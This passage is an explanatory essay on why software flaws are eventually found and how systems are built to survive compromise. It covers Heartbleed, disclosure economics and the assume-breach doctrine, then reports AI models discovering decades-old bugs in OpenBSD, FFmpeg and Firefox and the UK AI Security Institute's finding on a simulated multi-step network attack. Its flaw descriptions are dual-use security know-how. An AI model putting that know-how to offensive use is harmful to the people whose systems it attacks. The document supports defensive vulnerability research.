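# Why flaws in deployed software are eventually found, and how systems are designed to survive compromise

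## What a software vulnerability is and how one comes to light

A software vulnerability is a defect that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids, such as reveal a password or run a stranger's commands. Most defects are not vulnerabilities. A misplaced button, for example, irritates users but doesn't help an attacker. An exploit is a method or program that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the software that removes one. Disclosure means telling the software's maker, and later the public, about a vulnerability. Security specialists call a vulnerability a zero-day as long as nobody who could fix it knows about it, because the maker has had no days to prepare.

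Software in wide use contains vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet. Large programs run to hundreds of thousands of lines, the people who write them make mistakes, and no set of tests covers every situation a program may encounter. Wheeler (2014) calculates in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* that a program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and that a processor would need about 13.5 sextillion years to try them all. Testing alone therefore cannot show that a program is free of flaws. An organisation can divide a limited budget between finding and removing flaws and building systems that limit the damage when an attacker exploits one. The right split depends on how likely it is that somebody will find a given flaw, and on who finds it.

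Several kinds of people look for vulnerabilities. Software makers check their own products, and independent researchers, many of them employed by security companies, examine other people's software for money, for reputation or because their employer depends on it. Criminals search too. Seifried (2004), in a post to the security mailing list Bugtraq, observed that intruders need either a known flaw that nobody has fixed or a new one, and that by then spammers and other groups who profit from break-ins sometimes employed them. Intelligence agencies look for flaws they can use to spy, though they may also report what they find. In a statement reproduced in Schneier's *More on Heartbleed* (2014), US intelligence officials said their process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw leaned towards disclosure unless there was a "clear national security or law enforcement need". Schneier, a cryptographer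 and security writer, objected to including law enforcement in that exception.

In computer security, a white hat is someone who looks for flaws in order to report them, and a black hat is someone who looks for flaws in order to exploit them. Both use much the same skills.

### The life of a flaw

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), divided the life of a vulnerability into six events. At introduction, the maker releases software that contains the flaw. At discovery, someone finds it. The finder, or a small group around them, may then use it, which is private exploitation. At disclosure, someone publishes a description. In public exploitation, attackers at large use the flaw, and at fix release, a patch becomes available. The order varies, and disclosure and patch often come on the same day. After these events the vulnerability disappears slowly, because a patch protects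 only the machines on which someone installs it. Rescorla noted that large numbers of machines usually remain vulnerable months later.

The sequence of events depends on who finds the flaw. If a white hat finds it, intrusions begin only when it is disclosed, but if a black hat does, a few attackers can exploit it while the maker and the users are unaware of it. Rescorla thought this period of private exploitation would more often end because an alert operator noticed a break-in than because a second person found the flaw independently.

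Nearly all of these stages can be dated for Heartbleed, a vulnerability in OpenSSL. OpenSSL is a free library of code that many web servers use to encrypt their connections under a protocol called TLS. An optional part of TLS, the heartbeat, lets each side check that the other is still there. One computer sends a short message and a number stating its length, and the other sends the message back. The faulty code copied as many bytes as the number specified without checking it against the message's real length. An attacker could send almost nothing, state a length of 64 kilobytes, and receive the message followed by whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. US-CERT's *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)*, a US government alert, notes that the attacker could repeat this until the wanted secrets turned up. Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, tried the attack on its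 own services and reported on its website *The Heartbleed Bug* that it had obtained passwords, emails and the secret keys that prove a server's identity, without leaving a trace.

The Heartbleed flaw came from an ordinary mistake. *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (Schneier, 2014) recounts that a German graduate student, Robin Seggelmann, wrote the heartbeat code as an unpaid volunteer and a British consultant approved it. Seggelmann said afterwards that his reviewer had also missed the absent check. Anyone can read OpenSSL's source, but it came to 429,699 lines, and The Register (2014) judged that perhaps only these two people had studied the faulty part before other software makers adopted it. The code entered OpenSSL on 31 December 2011 and reached users with version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimates that between 24% and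 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable by the time the flaw became public.

Nobody reported the OpenSSL flaw for two years, until two teams found it independently within two weeks of each other. Neel Mehta of Google's security team found it on 21 March 2014. Google patched its own servers the same day and told the OpenSSL developers on 1 April. Codenomicon's engineers found the flaw on 3 April at about 09:30 Finnish time and reported it that afternoon to Finland's national cyber security centre, according to the centre's mailing-list message, *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160* (Eronen, 2014). It was still 2 April in California, which may be why Durumeric and colleagues give that date. The Finnish centre told OpenSSL on 7 April. Once the developers knew that two groups had found the flaw independently, they decided to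 release a patched version.

The double discovery, which Schneier called an odd coincidence, may be less odd than it looks. Apple had patched a serious flaw in its own TLS code that February, and news of such a flaw leads people to search related code. One case cannot show how often two parties find the same flaw, and researchers have since tried to measure this.

It is uncertain whether anyone exploited Heartbleed before it became public. Durumeric and colleagues searched stored traffic from three research networks and a decoy server on Amazon's cloud, and found no attempt to use the flaw before 7 April 2014. But their recordings covered only some months of the two years the flaw had existed, and could have missed a few careful attacks on chosen targets. Bloomberg reported that the US National Security Agency had known of the flaw for at least two years, which the agency denied. Some companies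 certainly knew of it before the public did. Google protected its own systems eleven days before it told OpenSSL, which could provide a fix for everyone else, and the web company CloudFlare heard on 31 March, a day before OpenSSL did. In the Illawarra Mercury's *google selfish over heartbleed security bug disclosure*, Lani Refiti of the Australian Information Security Association asked why Google had not told OpenSSL at once.

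OpenSSL announced the repaired version, 1.0.1g, at 17:49 UTC on 7 April and published its advisory on the flaw at 20:37. Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper, whose products contained the flaw, learned of it only then. The first attack that Durumeric and colleagues recorded came at 15:18 UTC on 8 April, less than 22 hours after the announcement.

The hundred most popular sites were all patched within 48 hours of disclosure. Among encrypted sites in the top million, about 11% were still vulnerable at that point and 3% on 4 June, and the share changed little after the first two weeks. A patch could not undo earlier leaks, so a site whose secret key might have been stolen also needed a new key and a new certificate, the electronic document used to verify that a key belongs to the site. Of the sites still vulnerable two days after disclosure, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month, and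 14% of those kept the old key, so the new certificate did not protect them if that key had been stolen.

### How people search

The oldest way to find a vulnerability is to read the code. Wheeler, relying on newspaper reporting, says that Mehta's team found Heartbleed by reviewing the source code. *The Fuzzing Files*, a blog run by the company ForAllSecure, says that both teams used automated tests, but the code-review account is more specific. Reading code needs no special equipment and can catch logic errors that never make a program crash. However, it is slow and depends on the reader noticing what is missing.

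Static analysis tools can do part of this reading by scanning source code for suspicious patterns without running it. Heartbleed belonged to a well-known class of error that many of these tools look for, but Wheeler reviewed the leading commercial products and concluded that none would have caught it in normal use. The OpenSSL code was too convoluted for the shortcuts the tools rely on. He knew of one exception, a free tool called CQual++, based on a report from an anonymous user who had run it after the flaw was public.

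Fuzzing tests a program by automatically generating large numbers of inputs, many of them malformed, feeding them to the program and checking for misbehaviour. In International Business Times' *Heartbleed Bug*, Codenomicon's chief executive David Chartier said, "We attack the software with unexpected messages and see how it reacts." Traditional fuzzers check mainly for crashes, but a server under a Heartbleed attack can send an overlong reply without crashing. Codenomicon's engineers came across the flaw while improving a feature that also tests for leaks of private data.

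Another method is to compare a program's patched code with the old code, since the lines that differ show where the flaw was. The Heartbleed patch made this easy. The developer Stephen Henson titled it *Add heartbeat extension bounds check* (Henson, 2014) and wrote in the accompanying note that the missing check could reveal up to 64 kilobytes of memory. When the source code is secret, searchers compare the compiled files instead, which takes more work. The maker already knows about any flaw found this way, but attackers can use it against machines that still run the old version.

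AI models can now combine several of these methods. A language model, a system trained on large amounts of text and program code, can read a function and flag places where a check may be missing. If it has access to the running program, it can write an input to expose the suspected flaw, try it, and use the result to revise its finding. Where this works, the amount of searching depends less on the number of trained people and more on the price of computing.

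### Found, found by an attacker, exploited

The statement that a flaw "will be found" often combines three claims that need separate evidence: that somebody will find the flaw, that an attacker will find it, and that the attacker will use it to do harm.

In Rescorla's notation, a piece of software contains V_all vulnerabilities, and people find V_found of them over its lifetime. If every flaw is equally likely to be the next one found, the chance that anyone ever finds a given flaw is V_found / V_all. A long list of reported vulnerabilities shows that V_found is large, but nobody can observe V_all. If V_all is huge, people can keep finding flaws for decades and still leave most of them undiscovered when the software goes out of use.

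When readers discussed the paper on a mailing list in June 2004, Rescorla pointed out that a flaw which a white hat finds and keeps quiet about causes no intrusions by itself. Attackers must either find it again or learn of it from someone's disclosure. Thor Lancelot Simon, another participant, objected that in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that how often flaws were rediscovered independently was an open question that had not been studied enough.

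The disagreement matters because disclosure has a cost of its own. It informs every attacker while many machines still lack the patch. Rescorla called the damage from public exploitation C_pub and the extra damage from a period of private exploitation C_priv. Someone who discloses a flaw brings about C_pub. Someone who stays silent brings about nothing if no one else finds the flaw, and C_priv + C_pub if a black hat does. With p_r as the probability of rediscovery, and on the pessimistic assumption that every rediscoverer is a black hat, disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

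p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

Suppose private exploitation would do a quarter as much damage as public exploitation. Disclosure is then worthwhile only if the chance of rediscovery exceeds 80%. If private exploitation would do four times as much damage, because spies and skilled thieves pick the most valuable targets, the threshold falls to 20%. The result depends on the relative damage and the chance of rediscovery, both of which are hard to observe. Rescorla expected private exploitation to do less damage than public exploitation, but conceded that there were no good data.

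Heartbleed offers evidence for both sides. All the attacks that researchers recorded came after disclosure, as one would expect from Rescorla's argument. But silence would not have kept the flaw secret, since Codenomicon found it within two weeks of Google. Codenomicon could not rule out that others had found it earlier, and wrote that it replaced its own keys "just in case we were not first ones to discover this".

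Durumeric and colleagues counted 5,948 attempts to exploit Heartbleed on the networks they watched in April 2014, two thirds of them from a single public service that tested servers for the flaw. Excluding the decoy, seven sources succeeded, against twelve machines. The damage elsewhere varied widely. Thieves took 28 bitcoins, then worth about $6,500, from customers of one exchange, which covered the loss. A breach at the US hospital company Community Health Systems that began with Heartbleed exposed the data of an estimated 4.5 million patients. How much an attacker gains from a flaw depends on what the attacker can reach through it. Heartbleed was so serious because the code that answered strangers' messages shared its memory with passwords and secret keys, which was an avoidable design decision.

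### Three positions and four questions

One view is that every flaw in deployed software will eventually be found, perhaps by an attacker, so builders should plan for their defences to fail. Planning this way is called "assume breach". A rival view is that makers can remove flaws before attackers find them, with better tools, safer programming languages and more searching. Another rival view is that many flaws stay unknown to everyone but their finder for years, so the finder can often keep one secret at modest risk to the public.

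The three part company on four questions:

- How often does a second party find the same flaw? Frequent rediscovery makes secrecy dangerous, and rare rediscovery weakens the case for reporting each flaw.
- Does fixing flaws run down the supply? Removal can succeed only if makers take flaws out faster than new code brings them in.
- Do fixes reach users before attackers do? If they arrive late, a flaw can do its worst damage after the maker has repaired it.
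- Does containment, the practice of limiting what an attacker can reach from one compromised part, work against capable attackers? If it seldom does, planning for compromise buys little, however certain the compromise may be.

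## The case that every deployed flaw will be found and compromise must be expected

The case for "assume breach" starts with how people search for flaws. A program that runs on hundreds of millions of machines is worth breaking into, so it attracts more searchers, honest and criminal, than a program with a few thousand users. Anyone who has a copy can study it for years, and the maker cannot recall the copies. Search methods also improve, so later tools may find flaws that every earlier tool missed.

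Knowledge of flaws also accumulates, because once somebody publicly describes a new kind of mistake, others can look for it in every older program. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a language model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic, and attributed its skill partly to "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs". When they asked the model to exploit known flaws in the Linux operating system, it referred in a few cases to walkthroughs other people had published.

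If this is right, the chance that a flaw has been found keeps growing for as long as the software stays in use. Some of the people searching are attackers, who don't announce what they find, so an owner cannot know which flaws attackers already know about. On this view, owners should build every system so that a successful attack does limited damage.

### When "eventually" is justified

Let h(t) be the discovery rate of a flaw: the chance per year, at time t after release, that somebody finds it, given that nobody has yet. Over a short interval dt the flaw escapes discovery with probability 1 − h(t)dt. Multiplying these probabilities over all the intervals up to time T gives the chance that the flaw is still unknown, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that somebody has found it:

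P(T) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt).

At a constant discovery rate of 5% a year, the chance that a flaw has been found is 39% after ten years, 78% after thirty and 92% after fifty. Over time, the chance approaches certainty for any rate that stays above some positive level, however low.

If the rate of discovery falls over time, a flaw may never be found. For example, if the rate starts at 10% a year and decays exponentially as h(t) = 0.1 × e^(−0.2t), its integral never exceeds 0.5, so the chance of discovery stays below about 39% even if people keep looking forever. With a slower decline, h(t) = 0.1/(1 + t), discovery is certain in the limit, but the chance reaches one half only after 1,023 years. Discovery is certain only if the integral grows without bound. This happens whenever the rate stays above some fixed positive level, and also for some falling rates, such as the second one here.

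Retiring a program also limits the total chance that anyone finds a flaw in it. If the flaw has a constant discovery rate of 5% a year and the last machine running the program goes out of service after eight years, that chance is 33%.

There are two reasons to expect the rate to fall. Searchers who have tried their methods on a piece of code move on to newer code. People also find the easy flaws first, so the average rate among the remaining flaws declines even if the rate for each one stays constant. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about heavily audited programs, where almost all the trivial bugs are gone and the rest are hard to find. But a new method can raise the rate for every flaw that the old methods missed. The claim that every flaw will eventually be found therefore depends on a forecast that new searchers and new methods will keep arriving while the software is in use.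 That forecast may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics.

Without a date, the claim that every deployed flaw will be found is also impossible to refute, because its defender can always say that a flaw will be found later. The claim is useful to a system's owner only if it covers a set period, such as the ten years the owner expects to run the system.

### Two very old flaws

Two discoveries that Anthropic announced in April 2026 support the forecast about new methods. Anthropic's researchers placed its model Claude Mythos Preview in an isolated environment with a program and its source code, asked it to find a vulnerability, and left it to read the code and run experiments.

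One of the flaws was in OpenBSD, an operating system that Anthropic notes has a reputation for security and runs firewalls. In 1998 OpenBSD added selective acknowledgement to its code for TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic. This feature lets a receiving computer report which stretches of data have arrived, so the sender resends only what is missing. The sender keeps a list of the gaps.

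OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported stretch lay within the expected range, but not the start. This was usually harmless by itself, but the code had a second mistake. If one report closed the only gap on the list and also revealed a new gap further on, OpenBSD deleted the only entry and then tried to attach the new entry to it, which crashed the machine. For this to happen, the start of the stretch had to be at or below the old gap and also above the highest byte the receiver had acknowledged, which looked contradictory. An attacker could make both comparisons come out true by placing the start about 2^31 away from the real range, because TCP numbers its bytes with 32-bit integers that wrap round to zero. Anyone who could reach an OpenBSD machine over TCP could still crash it this way 27 years after the code was added.

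The other flaw was in FFmpeg, a library that decodes video in many browsers, phones and streaming services. A frame of H.264 video consists of slices, and FFmpeg kept a table of which slice each block of the picture belonged to. The table used 65,535 to mean "no slice", but nothing stopped the slice counter from reaching that number. In a frame with 65,536 slices, FFmpeg would treat a nonexistent neighbouring block as real and write outside the memory it had set aside. The underlying mistake dated from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability.

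According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Anthropic said automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem. The error occurs only when a frame has tens of thousands of slices. Real video uses a handful per frame, and a test that never produces tens of thousands cannot trigger the error however often it runs the line. Fuzzing had therefore contributed very little to this flaw's discovery rate. A searcher that could read the code and work out which input would break it had a much better chance of finding the flaw.

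The search was cheap by the standards of governments and organised criminals. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20,000 running the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, which produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000.

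Both cases show that age does not make code safe. They are weaker evidence of danger, since the OpenBSD flaw allows only a crash, and Carlini and colleagues thought a working exploit for the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to build. They also cannot show that somebody will find every flaw, because people can calculate the age at discovery only for flaws that someone has discovered. Suppose searchers have found all 1,000 flaws in one program and, after the same lengths of time, 1,000 of the 100,000 flaws in another. The published lists would look identical, although 99% of the second program's flaws would still be unfound. Rescorla faced the same difficulty with V_all, the total number of flaws, which nobody can observe.

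The record also leaves out any discoveries that were kept secret. An intelligence agency might have found the OpenBSD flaw in 2005 and told no one, so 27 years is only the time to the first known discovery.

The flaw's age also doesn't establish how fast people find flaws in general, because Carlini and colleagues singled out the oldest flaw they had found. At a constant discovery rate of 10% a year, a given flaw has only a 7% chance of staying unknown for 27 years, so one flaw's survival might suggest a much lower rate, but about 67 of 1,000 such flaws would last that long by luck. The researchers wrote that the model had found thousands of other serious vulnerabilities, but at the time of the announcement, software makers had patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, and the researchers withheld the details of the rest.

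### Why an attacker needs only some of the flaws

The case for expecting compromise holds even if some flaws are never found. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and attackers have a 5% chance of finding each one within ten years and before the defenders do, independently of the others. On average, attackers would find five of the flaws, but the chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

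In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson used a related calculation to argue that money alone could not close the gap. He imagined that Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and steal a list of informers in Belfast. Brian's job is to stop him by learning of the bugs first. The software, a product like Windows 2000, contains 1 million bugs, and each takes an average of 1 billion hours of testing to find. Paddy has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of specialists with doctorates and the help of allied governments, which together give him the equivalent of 10 million hours of testing a year.

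If software has a million bugs, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being found in a given hour of testing, testing finds an average of one bug per thousand hours. Paddy, who tests for 1,000 hours a year, therefore finds one bug a year on average. Anderson stated that Brian finds 100,000 bugs in the same year and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. But Brian's 10,000,000 hours would yield only about 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance. Anderson's figures would require roughly ten times as many hours.

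| Tester | Hours a year | Bugs found in the first year | Chance of having found a given bug after one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paddy | 1,000 | 1 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| Brian, with the hours Anderson gave him | 10,000,000 | about 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| Brian, with ten times those hours | 100,000,000 | about 95,000 | 9.5% | 63% |

Anderson also wrote that Brian will have found Paddy's bug after ten years. That would be true if Brian found a different tenth of the bugs each year, but a random search increasingly turns up bugs he already knows. Even with the larger number of hours, his chance of having found it is 63%. By then Paddy has about ten bugs, and the chance that Brian knows all ten is roughly 1%. To have a 90% chance of knowing one particular bug, Brian would need 2.3 billion hours, or 230 years at the rate Anderson gave him. The corrected figures give Paddy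 a larger advantage than the printed ones.

The model assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find. In real software some are much easier, so two people are more likely to find the same ones. If the example also had 1,000 easy bugs, each taking a million hours to find on average, half of Paddy's discoveries would be easy bugs that Brian would almost certainly find within a year. The chance that Brian knows about a given discovery of Paddy's would rise from 1% to about 50%, which is why measured rates of rediscovery matter. But Paddy would still find one of the million hard bugs for every thousand hours he spends. Brian gains a real advantage only if the hard bugs are so few, or so hard to find, that Paddy rarely finds one.

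Anderson considered three ways out of what he called a "statistical trap":

- Perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security. Paddy then needs about 100,000 hours to find a useful one, so he must recruit a hundred volunteers or trade information with other groups. That is still a hundredth of Brian's yearly effort.
- One repair may remove many bugs together. If half of the security bugs are stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a temporary storage area, a new compiler might eliminate them all. (A compiler translates source code into instructions for the processor.)
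- Designers can make the part of the system on which security depends small enough for someone to find all its bugs. Anderson doubted that this would happen soon, because it would make applications harder to write, and companies that sell operating systems need to attract application developers.

He also gave a reason why defenders who find a flaw may not get it fixed. The head of an American intelligence agency who learns of a flaw in Windows can report it and protect 250 million Americans, or keep quiet and spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. The agency gets credit for its successful operations abroad, but its chiefs will probably never hear of the foreign attacks that reporting the flaw would have prevented.

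### How the doctrine developed

People planned for enemies to learn their secrets long before software existed. Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), listed six requirements for a military cipher. One was that the system, meaning the tables, code books and machines, must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The key, which the correspondents memorise and can change, had to stay secret. He reasoned that even without treachery, if too many people carried the secret material, any engagement in which one of them took part could expose it. Petitcolas, in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the modern version, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and designers should treat everything else as public.

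The mathematician Claude Shannon made the same assumption in 1949. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, he acknowledged that an enemy often doesn't know which cipher a message uses, but considered it pessimistic, and therefore safe, to assume the enemy does. He also thought this assumption realistic in the long run, because "one must expect his system to be found out eventually". Kerckhoffs and Shannon both expected the enemy to learn the design but not the key. Designers who follow the "assume breach" principle don't rely on secrets staying safe either, and plan for an attacker who already has a stolen password or controls a machine inside the network.

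Computer scientists were writing about that situation by the 1980s, as Bejtlich's *Strategy, Not Speed* (2014) documents. In 1980 James P. Anderson, an American consultant (not the Cambridge Anderson), proposed recording how people normally used a computer and looking for departures from the pattern. In 1985 Dorothy Denning and Peter Neumann designed a system to do this during an intrusion. They argued that finding and fixing every flaw was "not feasible for technical and economic reasons", and that even the most secure system could be abused by its own users. They therefore designed their detector to work without knowledge of the particular flaw. They conceded that an intruder who understood the detector might escape notice by changing his behaviour gradually.

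In 1986, Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, investigated a 75-cent discrepancy in the accounts and found an intruder who was looking for secrets for the KGB. Stoll chose to watch him, and saw him try to enter about 450 other computers. Only five sites contacted the laboratory to report an attempt.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) publicly took this position on 16 December 2010, when Debora Plunkett, who headed its work on protecting government networks, spoke at a security forum. "We have to build our systems on the assumption that adversaries will get in," eWEEK quoted her as saying. According to a longer quotation on the blog Securosis, she added that the agency had to assume none of its components were safe. Help Net Security's *NSA considers its networks compromised* lists the agency's measures as standardised equipment,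 constant auditing and sensors.

In the eWEEK article *Taking Heed to NSA’s Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, Rash (2010) thought her statement "wasn't exactly a revelation", but he had a recent example of why it mattered. WikiLeaks had just published diplomatic cables that Chelsea Manning, a US Army private, had copied. He explained that the network let anyone with physical access read the cables, whether or not their work required it. Manning didn't need a software flaw, so perfect code would not have prevented the leak.

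Microsoft published a paper on its own version of the doctrine on 11 November 2014. The announcement, Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (2014), describes an "Assume Breach" strategy in which employees attack the company's cloud services to test how well their colleagues detect and respond to the attacks. The paper made the practice better known, but Microsoft wrote that it had already worked this way for many years. Microsoft's *Security, Privacy, and Compliance in Windows Azure*, which uses an older name for the cloud service, already calls "assume breach" a key practice.

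Microsoft says in its technical documentation that it treats all applications, services, identities and networks, including its own, as insecure and already compromised. It attributes this policy to breaches at many organisations that had tried to prevent them, rather than to a breach of its own services. Microsoft's account of its own practice shows that a large operator adopted the policy, but not how much damage the policy prevented.

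### Whether the doctrine is defeatist

Some advocates have made the doctrine sound like surrender. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2012 that "if somebody wants to get in, they're getting in", and told his audience to accept it, according to O'Reilly's *Assume breach*. An IBM blog post argues from the other side that a dollar spent on prevention is worth a million spent on responding to a breach. No fixed ratio can be right, because the value of prevention depends on how likely the attack was and how much it would have cost. The post objects to neglecting prevention, but it agrees that firms should assume someone has already hacked them.

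The doctrine's holders say they don't neglect prevention. Microsoft's *Lessons Learned* tells organisations to keep making break-ins harder while assuming that a breach has happened or soon will. Rash also wrote that the aim was still to minimise breaches. The practical disagreement is about budgets. In 2016 Microsoft suggested that customers consider moving resources from preventing attacks to detecting and responding to them, and a firm that does so without a larger budget will spend less on prevention.

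Plunkett said in her speech that the most sophisticated adversaries would go unnoticed on the agency's networks, and Stoll's experience suggests that less sophisticated ones often do too. If so, detection will fail against the attackers an owner fears most. Owners must then rely more on limiting what each program and user can reach, because those limits do not depend on anyone noticing the intruder. The limits are laborious to set up, however. The Securosis post, which took Plunkett to mean dividing systems into compartments and planning for recovery, called the planning and reorganisation "mind-boggling".

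Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on the expected loss, which is the chance of a break-in multiplied by the damage it does. Suppose an organisation has a 20% chance each year of a break-in that would cost $10 million. Its expected loss is $2 million a year. Prevention that halves the chance would save $1 million a year, and so would containment that halves the damage. Doing both would reduce the expected loss to $500,000 a year. But if makers removed enough flaws to cut the yearly chance to one in a thousand, the same containment would save only $5,000 a year, and the organisation might reasonably do without it.

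## The case that flaws can be removed before attackers find them

In April 2026 Mozilla, which develops the Firefox web browser, argued that AI models had made it possible to remove nearly every serious flaw from software. Most software makers had long considered this impossible. Two older approaches also aim to eliminate flaws. Some programming languages prevent whole classes of mistakes, and formal verification proves mathematically that a program does what its specification requires.

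### Mozilla's argument

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concedes that the industry had quietly given up on eliminating exploits. Software makers instead tried to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with almost unlimited budgets could afford them, and too valuable for those attackers to use casually.

In Mozilla's view, attackers had the advantage because people could find flaws that machines could not. Fuzzing tests some parts of a browser well and others poorly. Experts find many of the rest by reasoning through the source code, but the work is slow and few people can do it. A browser's maker has to check all of the code, while an attacker can spend months of expert effort looking for a single flaw. If a machine can do the same reasoning cheaply, the maker can check everything, and the attacker gains much less from months of searching.

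Mozilla also wrote that "the defects are finite". Its programmers divide Firefox into modules so that people can reason about whether each one is correct, which limits how complicated the flaws can be. Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found every flaw the AI model found, and that it knew of no kind of flaw that people could find but the model could not.

Any program of finite length has a finite number of flaws, but its maker must still be able to find almost all of them, and faster than new code adds more. Mozilla's comparison also covers only flaws that somebody has found, so it would miss any kinds of flaw that neither people nor current models can recognise.

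Mozilla cautioned that programs may grow beyond human understanding as AI does more of the programming, and that their bugs may become more complex at least as fast as search tools improve. This is a serious problem for the argument, since Mozilla expected to find all the flaws in Firefox precisely because people had designed it to be understood.

### What the searches found

The evidence comes from two searches of Firefox. In the first, described in Anthropic (2026), the company's researchers used its model Claude Opus 4.6 for two weeks. After twenty minutes, the model reported a serious flaw in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. By the time the researchers had checked and submitted it, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program. It scanned nearly 6,000 files in all, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. Of these, 22 described vulnerabilities, including 14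 of high severity. Mozilla fixed only about five times that many high-severity flaws in all of 2025. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) notes that the other 90 or so reports did not concern security.

Mozilla then searched the code with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* points out that the official advisory for Firefox 150 has only 41 entries, because Mozilla grouped many bugs it had found itself under shared entries.

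A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. Mozilla bases the rating on symptoms such as a crash caused by misused memory, and generally does not check whether an attacker could build a working exploit. Even a usable flaw often gives an attacker control only of a sandboxed process, which has restricted access to the rest of the system. Mozilla removed 271 defects, but the number of attacks this prevented is therefore unknown.

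Mozilla had tried older language models, but they raised too many false alarms. The newer system requires a working test case for each suspected flaw, so Mozilla can discard claims that nobody can reproduce. One flaw it found was in how Firefox handled HTML tables. A table cell can extend over several rows, and Firefox stored the number of rows in a 16-bit field, which cannot hold a number above 65,535. A very short test page added more rows than that and made the number overflow. Fuzzers had missed this flaw for years, as they had missed the FFmpeg flaw.

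### Why the owner of the code gains more

Attackers can use AI models too, but finding a flaw helps the software's maker more than it helps them. The maker can search new code before users receive it, and Mozilla plans to scan each change as its programmers submit it. A fix also removes the flaw for everyone who installs the update, so an attacker who spent months finding it can then use it only against people who haven't updated.

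The maker also has less work to do than an attacker. A test case that causes a crash is enough to justify a fix, but an attacker must turn the flaw into an exploit and often needs several flaws to get through the browser's layers of defence. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaws it had found, several hundred attempts costing about $4,000 produced two working exploits. Both worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox.

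Finally, the maker can change the design. JavaScript objects inherit properties from shared templates called prototypes, and researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with the prototypes in its privileged process. Mozilla froze these prototypes by default instead of fixing each case. Its engineers later read the logs of the AI search and saw that the model had tried this kind of escape many times and failed.

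Some of these advantages may be temporary. Models have been better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, but Anthropic warned that this probably would not last long. According to The Next Web, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. Anthropic had restricted access to the model to give defenders a head start, but unauthorised users got in on the day it announced the programme by guessing the model's web address.

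Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Defenders also have to find nearly all the flaws. In the earlier example, attackers had a 99.4% chance of finding at least one of 100 flaws first. If the maker removes 90 of those flaws at random, that chance is still 40%, and it falls to 5% only when one flaw remains. The maker's real odds may be better, because flaws that a thorough search misses are probably harder for attackers to find too.

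In May 2026 Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. Firefox 159 fixed another 167 flaws in October, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026). That figure cannot be compared with the earlier ones because Mozilla had begun to publish a separate entry for each memory bug it found itself, as Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*.

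Finding flaws also helps only if somebody fixes them. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. An abandoned program has nobody to do this work. AI models can help by writing patches, and Anthropic has built tools that test whether a proposed patch removes the flaw without breaking the program. But Anthropic does not guarantee that a patch that passes these tests is good enough, so someone must still review it and send it to users. If nobody maintains the program, making its flaws easier to find may help only attackers.

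### Languages that prevent a class of flaw

Makers can avoid some of this searching by using a language in which certain mistakes are impossible. The most important of these involve memory. A program written in C or C++ reserves a block of memory, uses it and then releases it. The programmer must make sure that the program never reads or writes outside the block or uses it after releasing it. Either mistake is a memory-safety error. Heartbleed was one, because the faulty code read past the end of a message.

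A use-after-free is a bug in which a program uses memory it has already released. Mozilla's search found a 20-year-old case in Firefox's code for XSLT, a language for transforming documents. The code looked up an entry in a table and kept the entry's address. A nested call could then make the program rebuild the table elsewhere and free the old memory, but the code kept using the old address. That memory might now contain something else, including data from an attacker.

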